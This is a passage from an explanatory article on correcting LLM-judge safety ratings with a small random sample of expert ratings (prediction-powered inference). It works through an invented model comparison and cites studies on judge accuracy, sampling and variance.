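| Simple correction | 0.3 | 7.6 | 40 |
| Tuned correction | 0.3 | 5.9 | 65 |

At a correlation of 0.7, Var(*E* − *A*) is 2 × 0.23 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.138. The variance of the simple correction is therefore 0.23/600 + 0.138/60, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points. The simple correction is better than ignoring the judge only when the correlation is above 0.55, so at 0.3 it is worse. The tuned version avoids this by reducing the judge's weight from 0.64 at a correlation of 0.7 to 0.27 at 0.3.

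In the invented evaluation, the experts found a difference of −15 points. Suppose the judge found −20 on the same 60 prompts and −16 on the other 600. The simple correction gives −16 + (−15 + 20), or −11 points. At a correlation of 0.7, the tuned version gives −15 + 0.64 × (−16 + 20), or about −12.5, with an interval from −21 to −3 if the prompts are independent. Both estimates are smaller than the experts' because the judge found a larger difference on the experts' 60 prompts than on the other 600, which suggests that those 60 happened to suit the new version.

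The judge's ratings alone would have given an estimate of −16 with an interval from −20 to −12, which is much narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty about the judge's errors.

### How much a real judge helps

A correlation of 0.7 between the two sets of scores requires a very good judge, because each score is the difference between two verdicts and the judge can get either wrong. Suppose a judge correctly labels 80% of unsafe responses and 90% of safe ones for both model versions. With the unsafe rates in the invented evaluation, its verdicts correlate with the experts' at 0.69 for the old version and 0.62 for the new, but the per-prompt differences correlate at only 0.59. The judge's scores also vary more than the experts'. The simple correction then gives a standard error of 6.6 points, which is larger than with expert ratings alone, and the tuned correction gives 5.1.

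In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the tuned method on real model comparisons. They took 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 language models, treated a small random sample as the only human votes available, and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. Adding the judge increased the effective number of human votes by 20–25%, so 60 votes would be as informative as 72 to 75 without it. Other judges gave gains of 20–35%. For image classifiers, whose own confidence scores served as the predictions, the gain was about 50%.

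There may also be a limit to how many expert ratings a judge can replace. Han and Kim cite a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, correcting its bias can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In that case, 60 expert-rated prompts combined with the judge's ratings could be at most as informative as 120 expert-rated prompts alone.

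### Conditions for a valid correction

The experts' prompts must be a random sample of the same pool that the judge rates. If experts see only the prompts on which the judge reported a failure, they can correct its false alarms but not the failures it missed. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the intervals may no longer be valid without random sampling, though they also derive versions that adjust for some differences between the two sets. The developer in the invented evaluation would therefore need to assemble all 660 prompts first and choose the experts' 60 at random, rather than generate 600 easier prompts with a language model after the experts have finished.

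Experts also have to rate both versions' responses. Measuring the judge's accuracy once, on an older model, and reusing the result for each release can make the estimate worse. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models on the biology questions, the estimate moved from −12.7 to −33.0 points, further from the true +4.8. The tuned prediction-powered method, with separate ratings for each model, got the sign right but gave too large an estimate, at +14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7). Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when the judge is this inaccurate.

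Sixty prompts are too few to show that a judge is equally accurate on both versions. If it caught 14 of the old version's 18 unsafe responses and 5 of the new version's 9, its detection rate would be 22 points higher on the old version, with an interval from about −12 to +54.

The developer must not tune the judge on the experts' 60 prompts, because it would then make fewer errors on those than on the other 600. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation that fitted the predictor to the same labels used for the correction. When a tenth of the data had labels, similar to the 60 of 660 prompts (about 9%) here, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Fitting on one part of the labelled data and correcting on another, in rotation, brought coverage close to 95%.

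The judge's model, instructions and examples must also stay the same for both sets of prompts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples shown to a judge. Skewing the examples towards "yes" raised measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points. The plan should also name the judge, since different judges will give different corrected estimates.

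As in an analysis of expert ratings alone, the developer should account for related prompts by drawing whole scenarios at random for the experts and calculating the variances from scenario totals. If the design effect is 2 throughout, the tuned standard error in the example rises from 4.6 to 6.5 points, and the interval around −12.5 runs from about −26 to +1. That is narrower than the −34 to +4 from experts alone, but it still doesn't show superiority. Writing 600 more prompts from the same 20 scenarios would help much less. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to a similar problem in search, where people rate individual documents but the score describes a whole query.

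Finally, there must be enough expert ratings to estimate both the correction and the weight. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the tuned method beats using expert ratings alone only if the correlation between the judge's and experts' ratings exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of expert ratings. For roughly normal data and a very large pool, a standard formula gives a threshold of about 0.13 with 60 expert-rated prompts and 0.35 with ten.

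The interval can also be too narrow if the judge and the experts rarely disagree. If their scores matched on all 60 prompts, the estimated variance of the correction would be zero. But they could still differ on nearly 5% of all such prompts. If the judge's errors mostly favoured one version, that could shift the difference by about 5 points, which is as large as the developer's non-inferiority margin.
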